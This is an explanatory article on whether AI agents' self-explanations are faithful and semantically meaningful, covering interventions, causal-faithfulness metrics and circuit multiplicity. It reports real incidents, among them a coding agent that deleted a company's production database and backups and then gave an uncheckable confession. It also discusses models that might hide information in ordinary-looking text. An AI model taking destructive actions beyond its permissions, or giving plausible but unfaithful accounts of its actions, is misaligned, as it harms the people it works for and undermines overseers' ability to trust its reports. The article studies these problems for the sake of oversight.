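# Faithfulness and semantic meaningfulness in AI agents' explanations of their own behaviour

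## What a self-explanation is and what the two criteria ask of it

A self-explanation is an account of an AI agent's behaviour that the agent itself produces. Examples include a robot announcing where it is going and why, and a coding assistant answering a user who asks why it deleted a file. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, judge such explanations by several standards. Two of these, faithfulness and semantic meaningfulness, directly concern what happened inside the system, and an explanation can fail either one and still sound sensible. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the behaviour. An explanation is semantically meaningful if its reader understands its terms and those terms stand for the same things in the agent's computation as they do for the reader.

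### Agents, internal states and policies

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, keeps some internal record of them and chooses actions over time. The agents discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights set by training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some are language models (networks trained to continue text) that engineers have connected to tools such as a web browser or a file system.

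*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard formulation. At time t, the agent has an internal state zₜ, which a policy function π maps to an action, aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment then returns an observation oₜ₊₁, and a state-update function SU combines it with the old state and the action to give the next state, zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office with a blue room and a green room. In the morning its camera picks up a parcel in the blue room. By the afternoon the robot is in the corridor, where it cannot see the parcel, so the sighting can only guide it if some trace survives in its internal state, zₜ. The robot says "the parcel is in the blue room" and goes there. Whatever produced the trip passed through zₜ and π. But zₜ is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "parcel location", and an engineer could print them all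 without understanding them. This makes it difficult to find out how the robot's short, readable sentence relates to zₜ.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can teach the field, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. An agent may explain its own decisions or another's. Miller adds that people who ask why-questions have an alternative in mind. The robot's sentence answers "why the blue room rather than the green one?", but only for a listener who assumes that the robot is there to fetch parcels. It does not answer "why now rather than after recharging?" So the sentence reports one belief (shorthand for information in the internal state about how the world is) and leaves out goals and plans.

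### Before, during and after the action

An agent can produce its explanation before, during or after the action. This timing determines which causal links between the explanation and the action are possible.

At each step, a component of the delivery robot reads the robot's internal state and reports part of it in words. This component is usually a decoder, trained to translate the robot's internal numbers into readable terms. In the simplest design, the report goes only to the listener. In other designs, it also goes back into the robot as an input, so it can influence the robot's next state and action.

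Language models more often write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) expresses this order and its reverse as conditional probabilities. With x for the input, e for the explanation and a for the answer or action, a model that reasons first draws e from p(e | x) and then a from p(a | x, e). The formula conditions the action on the explanation, but it does not guarantee that the explanation affects the action, since the model may have taken the same action from x alone.

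In the reverse order, the model first draws the action a from p(a | x) and then the explanation e from p(e | x, a), as when it answers "why did you do that?". The explanation cannot have influenced the action, but it can still be accurate. According to *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), producing it is "simply another execution of the language model", a fresh run on a prompt that contains the earlier output. Whether that run can draw on anything about the first one, beyond what an outsider could read in the transcript, is an empirical question.

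"Self-explaining" also has an older, narrower meaning, which can cause confusion. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reserves the term for systems that produce the explanation as part of making the prediction, and uses "post-hoc" for anything that takes an additional operation afterwards. By that definition, a chatbot's answer to "why did you do that?" is post-hoc rather than self-explaining, even though the chatbot wrote it. In the wider sense now common for language models, all three kinds are self-explanations.

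### The two criteria and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They urge researchers to treat it as a matter of degree, because any explanation only approximates that process and loses information. Their description doesn't specify which process the explanation has to match, or how closely.

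To be semantically meaningful, the robot's explanation must use words the listener understands, such as "parcel" and "blue room", and something in the robot's state must represent that the parcel is in the blue room. The second condition is harder to establish, because a network can learn to produce English words without using them as English speakers do.

Both criteria differ from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility depends on the audience as much as on the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a lay reader, while a doctor would notice flawed reasoning or invented content. Language models easily produce plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024)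 attributes this to their training, first on enormous quantities of human writing and then on human feedback, which enables them to give coherent, human-sounding reasons. The coherence of these reasons is not evidence about the computation behind the model's behaviour.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even careful readers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness for themselves, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not have needed the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility, however the question is worded. Miller similarly distinguishes an explanation of the actual decision process from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good. "The blue room is the quickest one to check" could be an excellent justification for the robot's trip even if that reason played no part in its decision to go there.

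Semantic meaningfulness is easier to mistake for plausibility, since both depend on the reader. The agent in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* attributed the loss to "my own carelessness". Readers know the word, and it is convincing as an apology. In a person, carelessness would mean a lapse of attention when more attention was available. It is unclear what it would correspond to in a neural network's computation, and until someone can say, the explanation has passed only the first half of the test.

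### Changing one thing and watching the rest

Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Most of these tests are interventions, in which the researcher sets one variable by hand and observes the effect. The variable may be an input, a report or an internal activation, which is one of the numbers inside the network. Supplying a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in chosen respects, is an intervention on the input. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish tests of that sort from those in which the experimenter alters the explanation itself.

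To test the robot with a counterfactual input, the experimenter reruns the day with the parcel on the green room's table and everything else the same. If the robot now says "green" and goes to the green room, its sentence and its route both depend on where it saw the parcel. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sighting may affect the sentence through one pathway and the route through another.

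To intervene on the report, the experimenter swaps "blue" for "green" in the sentence before it goes back into the robot. If the robot turns round and heads for the green room, it uses its own reports. If it carries on to the blue room, it doesn't use them, but the original report may still have been accurate, because a report can describe behaviour without influencing it.

The table lists four ways the robot could work internally. In each, it says "the parcel is in the blue room" and goes there.

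| Criteria met | What lies behind the sentence | What sends the robot to the blue room |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A stored parcel location, set to "blue room" | The same stored location |
| Semantic meaningfulness only | A stored parcel location, set to "blue room" | A fixed patrol that starts in the blue room |
| Faithfulness only | A private code: the robot emits this sentence whenever the blue room is the nearest unvisited room | The blue room's being the nearest unvisited room |
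| Neither | A stock phrase that training rewarded because customers liked it | A fixed patrol that starts in the blue room |

An onlooker in the corridor sees and hears the same thing in all four cases and will find the robot's explanation equally plausible each time. An experimenter who can edit the stored location can tell some of these cases apart. Changing the record to "green room" changes both the sentence and the route in the robot that meets both criteria, but only the sentence in the patrolling robot with a real parcel record.

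The private code is harder to judge. An engineer who had worked out the code would find the robot's report an exact account of what moves it, but anyone who takes the words as English comes away with a false belief about why it moved. One could fairly object that an explanation which misinforms its reader about the cause should not count as faithful. Whether the report is faithful depends on whether faithfulness is a property of the signal alone or of the signal as its reader understands it. If it depends on the reader's understanding, the two criteria are not fully independent.

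None of the four cases depends on where the parcel really is. If a colleague moved it at noon, the robot that meets both criteria is wrong about the parcel's location, but its sentence is still a faithful and meaningful account of why it went to the blue room. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can give an incorrect answer together with an accurate account of how they reached it. Such an account is useful to anyone trying to find the fault.

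### Where the pairing comes from

Both criteria appear in the abstract of *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) claimed that their method let agents generate "faithful and semantically-meaningful explanations of their own behavior". They trained the agents in a simulated building of coloured rooms, and the agents' messages named the room that held the object they had to find. The delivery robot is a simplified version of these agents.

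Roy and colleagues wanted both at once because of what they saw as the failings of existing methods. They list five requirements for an explanation system. It should be faithful and grounded, which means that outside users know what its terms mean. The three practical requirements are that it allow explanations in many forms, interfere little with the agent's performance and work for networks of any size. Explanations tend to meet one of the first two requirements but not the other. An engineer can use the network's internal numbers as the explanation, which is faithful because those numbers cause the output, but unreadable. Adding an ordinary decoder gives readable terms, but Roy and colleagues argue that it shows only that the state contains some information, which the policy may not use, as with the patrolling robot's accurate parcel record.

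### When people rely on the account

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Asked why, the agent produced a fluent confession. In the version quoted in Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only a staging area, a copy for testing, and had acted on its own to fix a credential mismatch.

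Parts of that account are easy to check. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, confirmed that the rules the agent listed matched Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. A log can show whether the agent opened the provider's documentation before it acted. But the agent's actual explanation is the sentence about the guess, which a log of actions cannot confirm. That sentence may describe something that happened in the computation, or it may be what a person in that position would be expected to say.

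The difference matters for what the company does next. A clear warning in the documentation might prevent another deletion if a false assumption about staging caused this one, but if the agent would have deleted the volume anyway, the warning is useless and only tighter permissions will help. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn that convincing but wrong explanations create unsupported confidence in a model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to look further.

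*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations do help predict what a model will do, so such accounts may still be useful. In Crane's case, an engineer could check the agent's explanation by restoring a copy of the system to the moment before the deletion and adding one line to the agent's input, stating that the volume also serves production. If the agent still deletes the volume, its guess about staging was not the deciding factor. The same model can behave differently on identical input, so the engineer would have to repeat the trial many times both with and without the added line.

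## What an explanation must match to be faithful

The engineer who reruns the PocketOS deletion with one line added is checking the agent's explanation against one fact, whether its guess about staging made a difference. The same explanation could get a different result when checked against other facts, such as what the network computed on the way to the deletion. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition doesn't specify which facts an explanation must match, and they ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They found that researchers had mostly answered by devising tests, each based on its own unstated assumptions about what faithfulness requires.

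An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in its input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, so they do better with the system than without it. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any of its answers.

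### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg saw a trend of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Researchers would refute an explanation method by finding an input for which the explanation didn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and thought this approach was unproductive, because such an input always exists. Every explanation loses information, so different computations must share the same explanation, which will be inaccurate for some of them.

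Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness either by model and task or by region of the input, down to a single decision. A method might be faithful enough for judging the tone of film reviews but not for answering questions. People who rely on agents will often need the finer grading by input. If a delivery robot's explanations are accurate on nine days out of ten, an office manager still can't tell whether today's are accurate unless someone can say what the bad days have in common. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to build an actual scale, and Sun, writing six years later, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

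### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the existing tests to three assumptions, which they stated but did not defend. One of these, the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If it holds, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this kind of argument in 2019, when they trained models to mimic an existing one but yield different explanations. An explanation that can make predictions itself, such as a decision tree, would also have to make the same predictions as the model it explains.

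The assumption fails even for very simple machines. Suppose two robots each enter the blue room when exactly one of its two lamps is on. One robot computes "at least one lamp is on, and not both". The other computes "the left is on and the right is off, or the right is on and the left is off". The robots behave identically for all four possible combinations of lamp states, but they use different intermediate steps. A method that gave both robots the same step-by-step explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

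The prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, can fail in both directions. Kindermans and colleagues relied on it when they proposed shifting every input by a constant and checking whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. But a robot that goes to the blue room on Monday to fetch a parcel may go there on Tuesday, with its battery slightly lower, to reach the charger. The inputs hardly differ and the decision is the same, yet a faithful explanation has to change. Similar reasoning can also lead to different decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma from a prompt can change a language model's output. If the model had given two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, removing the comma may have changed which answer ranked first with almost no change in the computation.

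The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour each word of the input by its importance, depend on this assumption. So do erasure tests, which delete the supposedly important words and check whether the decision changes. In the two-lamp robots, neither lamp contributes independently, because switching on the left lamp brings a robot in if the right lamp is off and keeps it out if the right lamp is on. In Sun's example from automated fact-checking, the match between the name "Rodney" in a claim and the same name in the evidence supports the verdict, but separate scores for the two words cannot show that.

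Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models may still predict a sentiment after the experimenter has removed every word that expresses one. They take this as a reason to distrust erasure tests on such models, but concede that it can also count against the explanation. If the explanation was that the decision needed those words, the test has refuted it. If it was only that the words were enough, it may still be right, because something else could have led to the same decision once they were gone.

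### Does randomness refute the model assumption?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the model assumption for a reason specific to language models. The same model, given the same prompt, can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so "the same predictions" has no clear meaning even when comparing a model with itself.

How much damage this does depends on what counts as a prediction. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate sampling step then draws one. If it gives "blue" 60% and "green" 40%, it will name different rooms on different runs, although the network does the same work each time up to the draw. One can avoid the difficulty by comparing the probabilities instead of the words. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, recorded them when they tested explanations from Meta's Llama 2 models,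 and generated text by always taking the most probable word, which reduces variation. To measure how far a change in the input had moved a model, they used the total variation distance,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the change. A shift from 60/40 to 50/50 gives a distance of 0.1, even if the word drawn happens to be "blue" both times.

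This repair is incomplete, partly because the arithmetic inside the network is not perfectly repeatable either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated measurements on three small language models with a different batch size, the number of inputs a computer processes together. The largest discrepancies in the raw scores from which a model derives its probabilities were between 0.125 and 0.5, depending on the model, which is enough to reverse a near-tie. Sampling also matters more when a model writes at length. Each sampled word becomes part of the input for the next, so two runs of an agent that reasons for a page before it acts can start alike and end in different computations. The two runs then need different explanations.

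Nondeterminism complicates the model assumption without refuting it, but the assumption would be false even if every model were deterministic. The two-lamp robots are a counterexample because they make the same predictions and involve no randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that models with comparable performance can produce substantially different explanations, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models with identical performance can differ arbitrarily in their mechanisms. These claims are suggestive but not quite counterexamples, since the assumption concerns models that make the same predictions, and two equally accurate models can make mistakes on different questions.

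The advice from Herrewijnen and colleagues not to treat a single run as definitive is sound in any case. Randomness also affects what a faithful explanation should contain. When the probabilities were 60/40, no fact about the parcel explains why this run came out "blue" rather than "green", so an accurate answer would mention that it was a close call.

### Behaviour, deciding factors and computation

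An explanation can be faithful to an agent's behaviour across inputs, to the factors that decided a particular case, or to the agent's internal computation. Suppose a delivery robot says it goes wherever it has seen a parcel, and the courier who leaves parcels in the blue room always leaves the door open. Over 200 days, the robot's explanation correctly predicts every trip. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls this kind of match behavioural faithfulness, meaning that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs.

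Then an engineer opens the door on a morning with no parcel, and the robot goes in. When there is a parcel inside but the door is shut, it stays away. The robot had made all 200 trips because the door was open, so an explanation that predicted every trip was still wrong about why each took place.

How well an explanation matches behaviour depends on which inputs are included. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a faithful interpretation as one whose output stays within a fixed margin of error across the inputs of a chosen task. If the 200 days had included a few with a parcel but no open door, or an open door but no parcel, the robot's explanation would also have failed to match its behaviour.

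An explanation can also get the deciding factors right and the computation wrong. One of the two-lamp robots says, "I came in because at least one lamp was on, and not both." Any experiment with the lamps will be consistent with this explanation. But if this is the robot that computes "left only, or right only", it never computed whether at least one lamp was on, and nobody could discover that without looking inside it.

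This difference matters in a dispute about what researchers can learn from changing inputs. According to Siegel and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank argued that many so-called faithfulness tests measure only self-consistency, because they ignore a model's inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input shifts the model's output probabilities, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning process depends on that input in that context. This is a good defence of such tests as evidence about deciding factors, but the two-lamp robot shows that it does not extend to the computation. Siegel and colleagues add that internal tests can also mislead. One method used a model's activations to detect when it gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

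Sun's experiments are further evidence that the word "faithfulness" covers several properties. When Sun trained models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, their scores on other measures did not consistently improve.

### Leaving out a cause and naming an idle one

An explanation can misdescribe the deciding factors by leaving out one that made a difference or by naming one that made none. The Cursor agent's "guess" made no difference if the engineer's rerun still ends in a deletion. If an earlier instruction to finish quickly did make a difference, the agent's confession left out a deciding factor.

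An explanation can omit factors that influenced the behaviour or include factors that did not, and avoiding one error makes the other more likely. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation which repeats the whole input word for word will never omit an influential part of it, but will be useless. Tests that count the factors an explanation mentions therefore need to penalise both errors.

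Whether it is worse for an explanation to include an irrelevant factor or omit a relevant one depends on its use. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a patient trying to reduce cardiac risk with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The patient needs a list without irrelevant factors, because acting on one would change nothing. The scientist knows enough to discard irrelevant factors, but might miss a discovery if a relevant one is left out. People who oversee AI agents are often in the scientist's position. Siegel and colleagues hope that overseers could scan explanations for signs of bias, deception or power-seeking, but a scan cannot catch a motive that the explanation omits.

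### Four notions of faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues separate two properties that researchers had been studying under one name. Explanatory faithfulness is accuracy about the factors behind a decision, whether the explanation came before or after the decision. (*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* uses the same term for an explanation's match with the network's intermediate activations.) Causal faithfulness also requires the model's answer to depend on its written reasoning. Researchers usually test this by editing or deleting parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. "Causal dependence" is a better name for this added requirement, because any change in the answer satisfies it.

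Roy and colleagues define a different pair, correlational and causal faithfulness. Suppose the robot names room z in its report and then visits room r. Correlational faithfulness is how often the two rooms match when nobody interferes, or P(r = z). Causal faithfulness is how often the robot goes to another room, z′, when the experimenter overwrites the report with z′, or P(r = z′ | do(z := z′)), where "do" marks a value set by hand.

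| Notion | What has to hold | What would show it in the delivery robot | Open to an account given after the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory faithfulness | The explanation is accurate about the factors behind the decision | The factor it names is the one that changes the route | Yes |
| Correlational faithfulness | Report and behaviour agree when nobody alters anything | It goes to the room it names | Yes |
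| Causal dependence | Altering the explanation alters the behaviour, in any direction | After "blue" becomes "green", it does something different | No |
| Causal faithfulness | The new behaviour fits the altered explanation | After "blue" becomes "green", it goes to the green room | No |

The phrase "causal faithfulness" therefore means different things in the two papers. Suppose the overwritten report makes the robot stop in the corridor. Its behaviour depends on the report, which is enough to meet Siegel and colleagues' added requirement, but the robot fails Roy and colleagues' test because stopping does not fit "the parcel is in the green room". Siegel and colleagues recognise this gap and warn that a model may come to use language differently from people, through gradual drift or because training has rewarded it for hiding information in ordinary-looking text. Its answers would then depend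 on its written reasoning, but anyone who read that reasoning in its ordinary sense would be misled.

In an experiment on neurons rather than explanations, Yavuz found that a model can depend on neurons that show no sign of carrying information about the particular question. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries hardly changed the margin, because the values were nearly constant from one question to the next.

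### Does a faithful explanation have to be a cause of the action?

Causal dependence and causal faithfulness both require the explanation to lie on the causal path to the action. One can argue that any faithful explanation must do so:

1. A faithful explanation describes what produced the action, and not something that merely accompanied it.
2. Whatever produced the action lies on a causal path to it, so changing it could change the action.
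3. A report that goes only to the listener is not on such a path, and overwriting it changes nothing that the robot does.
4. Therefore such a report is not faithful, and a faithful report must lie on the path.

Roy and colleagues make the narrower claim that a decoder whose output goes only to the listener is structurally incapable of causal faithfulness. This follows from premise 3 and their definition. The general conclusion does not follow, because premises 1 and 2 are about the thing described, while premise 3 is about the description. A car's speedometer can show the right speed without turning the wheels. Similarly, if a stored parcel location drives both the robot's sentence and its route, the sentence is a true account of the trip even though nothing in the robot reads the sentence.

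The argument needs a further premise, that a report should count as faithful only if people can check it by intervening on it. Roy and colleagues give reasons for wanting that ability. Their gold standard is a causal model of the agent whose accuracy people can test by intervention while the agent is running, even in situations unlike those it met in training. People can check a report by overwriting it only if it lies on the causal path. Changing one word in such a report is far easier than finding the parcel's location among thousands of unlabelled numbers. But the engineer can also check a report by moving the parcel, or by editing the stored location if it can be found. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer agents whose reports lie on the path, because people can test them more easily, but no reason to think that other reports are false.

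An explanation that lies on the path to an action may still have little effect on it. If the robot receives its own report back as an input, its memory already contains the same information, so training does little to make it use the report. Roy and colleagues designed their self-talk method, described in its own section below, to overcome this. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar warning about models whose designers call them inherently interpretable. They think these models should face the same tests as any other.

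Overwriting also has a weakness as a test. A robot that heads for the green room after the swap may be following the new sentence as it would an instruction. The experiment shows that such a sentence can steer the robot, but not whether the original sentence was steering it before the swap, especially if the robot's memory alone would have been enough to guide it.

Siegel and colleagues give a further reason for keeping accuracy and dependence apart. In 2024, they expected that more powerful models might solve a growing range of tasks without writing out any reasoning. If an explanation had to be on the causal path to be faithful, no explanation of how a model solved those tasks could be faithful.

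### Can several explanations be equally faithful?

Two different explanations of the same behaviour can both be accurate if they describe it at different levels of detail, as with "the robot went because the parcel was in the blue room" and "the robot went because these forty neurons were active". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* argues more generally that interpretations cannot be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. The difficult cases are explanations that contradict each other at the same level.

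Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the two-lamp rule, which logicians call exclusive or (XOR). The network was small enough for them to enumerate candidate explanations. They first listed every circuit, or part of the network, that computed XOR perfectly with the rest removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, keeping only readings that fitted the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 acceptable readings on average, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

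They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. In a perfect match, altering the neurons had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so contradictory explanations met a stricter standard than agreement with behaviour.

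When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. The researchers accept that language models differ drastically from these small networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple explanations disappears with scale has to show why.

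Later work suggests that it doesn't disappear. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences where it has to work out which of two people received something. They found one subnetwork, then searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. Both always preferred the right name, and they had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Neither seems to be an unused backup. Removing the smaller one from the full model leaves about 93% of the other in place, but accuracy drops to 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Part of that drop may come from losing the 96 shared connections.

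Yavuz found something similar with questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they had taken on the simpler question of who the film's main character is, the model's answer changed from Scar to Simba. Often a few of the 12 were enough. In three small models, changing the full group reversed the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could also reverse it. Yavuz judged this from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check it in generated text. Such pairs of subsets were more common when a model was less confident, but Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory.

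Better tests can remove some of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a system in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle which is right. Setting A to 0 in the full system while X is 1 leaves the output at 1 because B is still 1, but the circuit containing only A would give 0. Setting B to 0 rules out the other circuit in the same way, so only the explanation that includes both nodes predicts every result.

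The choice of test can also create disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey's conclusion that faithfulness scores for circuits reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. For example, Yavuz's capital-city neurons look important when researchers set them to zero but irrelevant when they swap in values from other questions.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, or whether it is enough that it predicts the system's behaviour and allows people to control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but give the same experimental predictions. For agents, the answer depends on whether the rival explanations predict different results for any experiment that someone could run. If two accounts of the PocketOS deletion differ on whether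 a warning would have prevented it, they are not equally faithful, and the engineer's rerun can help to decide between them. If they predict the same result for every such experiment and differ only on which neurons produced the behaviour, the company can act on either. A mismatch between the agent's account and an engineer's circuit diagram is then not enough to show that the agent was wrong.

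## What it takes for an explanation to mean what it says

Semantic meaningfulness has two parts. The reader must understand the words of an explanation, and those words must refer to the same things in the agent's computation as they do for the reader. Without this shared reference, an agent's account and an engineer's circuit diagram can't contradict each other. For example, "The parcel is in the blue room" can conflict with a diagram of a robot's memory only if "blue room" stands for the same room in the robot's computation as it does for the listener.

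The two parts fail differently. If a robot reports in Finnish to an English-speaking office manager, the manager needs a translator and may need nothing else. If the robot instead uses English words as a private code, the manager has no reason to ask for a translator.

### Fluency, truth and faithfulness

An explanation's fluency is a poor guide to whether it is meaningful. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) describes HEX-RL, an agent for text-adventure games that fills in templates to turn facts in its memory into English sentences such as "Forest is in the north of house". That sentence is clumsy, but it is meaningful if the agent's internal map has the forest there. "I weighed the options carefully" is much more fluent, but it may be impossible to say what "weighed" refers to in the network that generated it.

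Meaning is also separate from truth, because a sentence has to mean something before it can be false. Meaning is more closely related to faithfulness, because nobody can check whether an explanation names the right cause without first deciding what its words refer to. Even so, a statement can be meaningful without explaining the behaviour, as the patrolling robot's report of its parcel record was meaningful but didn't explain its route. Every test of faithfulness depends on an assumed reading of the words, usually the ordinary one.

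*Semantic Meaningfulness*, a 2023 paper by Höllig and colleagues, uses the phrase in a second sense. It applies it to counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. A counterfactual is meaningful in this sense if it respects causal relations in the real world. Advice to a loan applicant to gain a doctorate without getting any older would fail. The paper proposes two metrics for this property and tests nine methods on data with known causal structure. None of the methods that ignore causal structure passed consistently. The property concerns how well an example fits the world, not whether the explanation's terms correspond to anything inside the model.

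### Meaning on the way out and on the way in

For an agent that hears its own messages, a word has two meanings, which can differ. One meaning of "red" is the state the agent is in when it says "red", and the other is what hearing "red" makes the agent do. In most people the two match, so someone who says "red" when they see red also looks for something red when told to. In a network, one set of weights produces the message and another processes it, so the two meanings match only if training makes them match.

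Suppose a robot says "blue" when its record puts the parcel in the green room, and goes to the green room when it hears "blue". Its messages work as notes to itself, because it misuses the word in the same way when speaking and listening, but they mislead everyone else. Now suppose the robot's reports match its record in ordinary English, but hearing "blue" would still send it to the green room. If the robot normally follows its memory and ignores the messages, this mismatch will appear only when an experimenter makes it rely on a message.

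Training the message against the true state of the environment, as Roy and colleagues do with the self-talk agent described in the next section, fixes what the message means when the agent produces it, but doesn't by itself determine what the agent does with it afterwards.

### An agent that always goes to the wrong room

Suppose an agent relies entirely on its messages, each of which names one of four rooms: blue, green, red or yellow. The message "blue" sends it to the green room, "green" to the red room, "red" to the yellow room and "yellow" to the blue room. An experimenter replaces its messages with random room names and records where it goes.

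Whenever the new name differs from the old one, the agent changes its destination, so the messages obviously influence it. Information theory can say how much. With M for the name and R for the room the agent visits, the mutual information is

I(M; R) = Σ p(m, r) log₂ [ p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r)) ].

Four combinations of name and room occur, each with probability 1/4. For each, the ratio in the brackets is (1/4)/(1/16) = 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2, so the total is 2 bits, the most that a choice among four names can carry. Yet the agent never goes to the named room, while an agent that ignored its messages and picked rooms at random would go there 25% of the time.

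| How the agent responds to a name | Goes to the named room | Information carried |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the named room | 100% | 2 bits |
| Ignores the name and picks a room at random | 25% | 0 bits |
| Goes to the next room in the cycle | 0% | 2 bits |
| Obeys "blue" but rotates the other three names | 25% | 2 bits |

Roy and colleagues' causal-faithfulness score is a test of this kind. It is the share of trials in which the agent goes to the room named in the replacement message, and it measures influence and meaning together. A high score is good evidence of both, since an agent is unlikely to keep reaching the named room unless it uses the message and reads it in the ordinary way. A low score doesn't show which one failed.

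In the cyclic case there is at least a clue, because an agent that ignored its messages would not miss the named room every time. The agent that obeys only "blue" gives no such clue, because it scores 25%, exactly what chance would produce. Of the 24 ways to pair four names with four rooms, nine match no name to its own room, eight match one, six match two, and one matches all four. An agent that picked its code at random would therefore score 25% on average, the same as an agent that ignored its messages.

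The remedy is to keep the whole table of names against rooms instead of a single percentage. The table shows the code, so anyone with the table can translate the messages and predict every trip. The messages then seem meaningful, at least to those readers, if the code is simple and holds outside the test. But if the translation of "blue" depends on the time of day, the battery level and the last three rooms visited, the reader is getting the explanation from the table rather than from the message.

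### Concept scores that carry more than their label says

Raw activations are the extreme case of terms that the agent uses but people can't read. Concept bottleneck models are meant to make a network use readable terms. One part of the network, g, predicts a list of expert-chosen concepts, such as "bone spurs present", from the input x. A second part, f, computes the answer from those predictions, so the output is f(g(x)). These models classify images and don't describe their own behaviour, but each concept score resembles a report that lies on the causal path to the decision. Setting a score by hand is equivalent to overwriting the robot's message.

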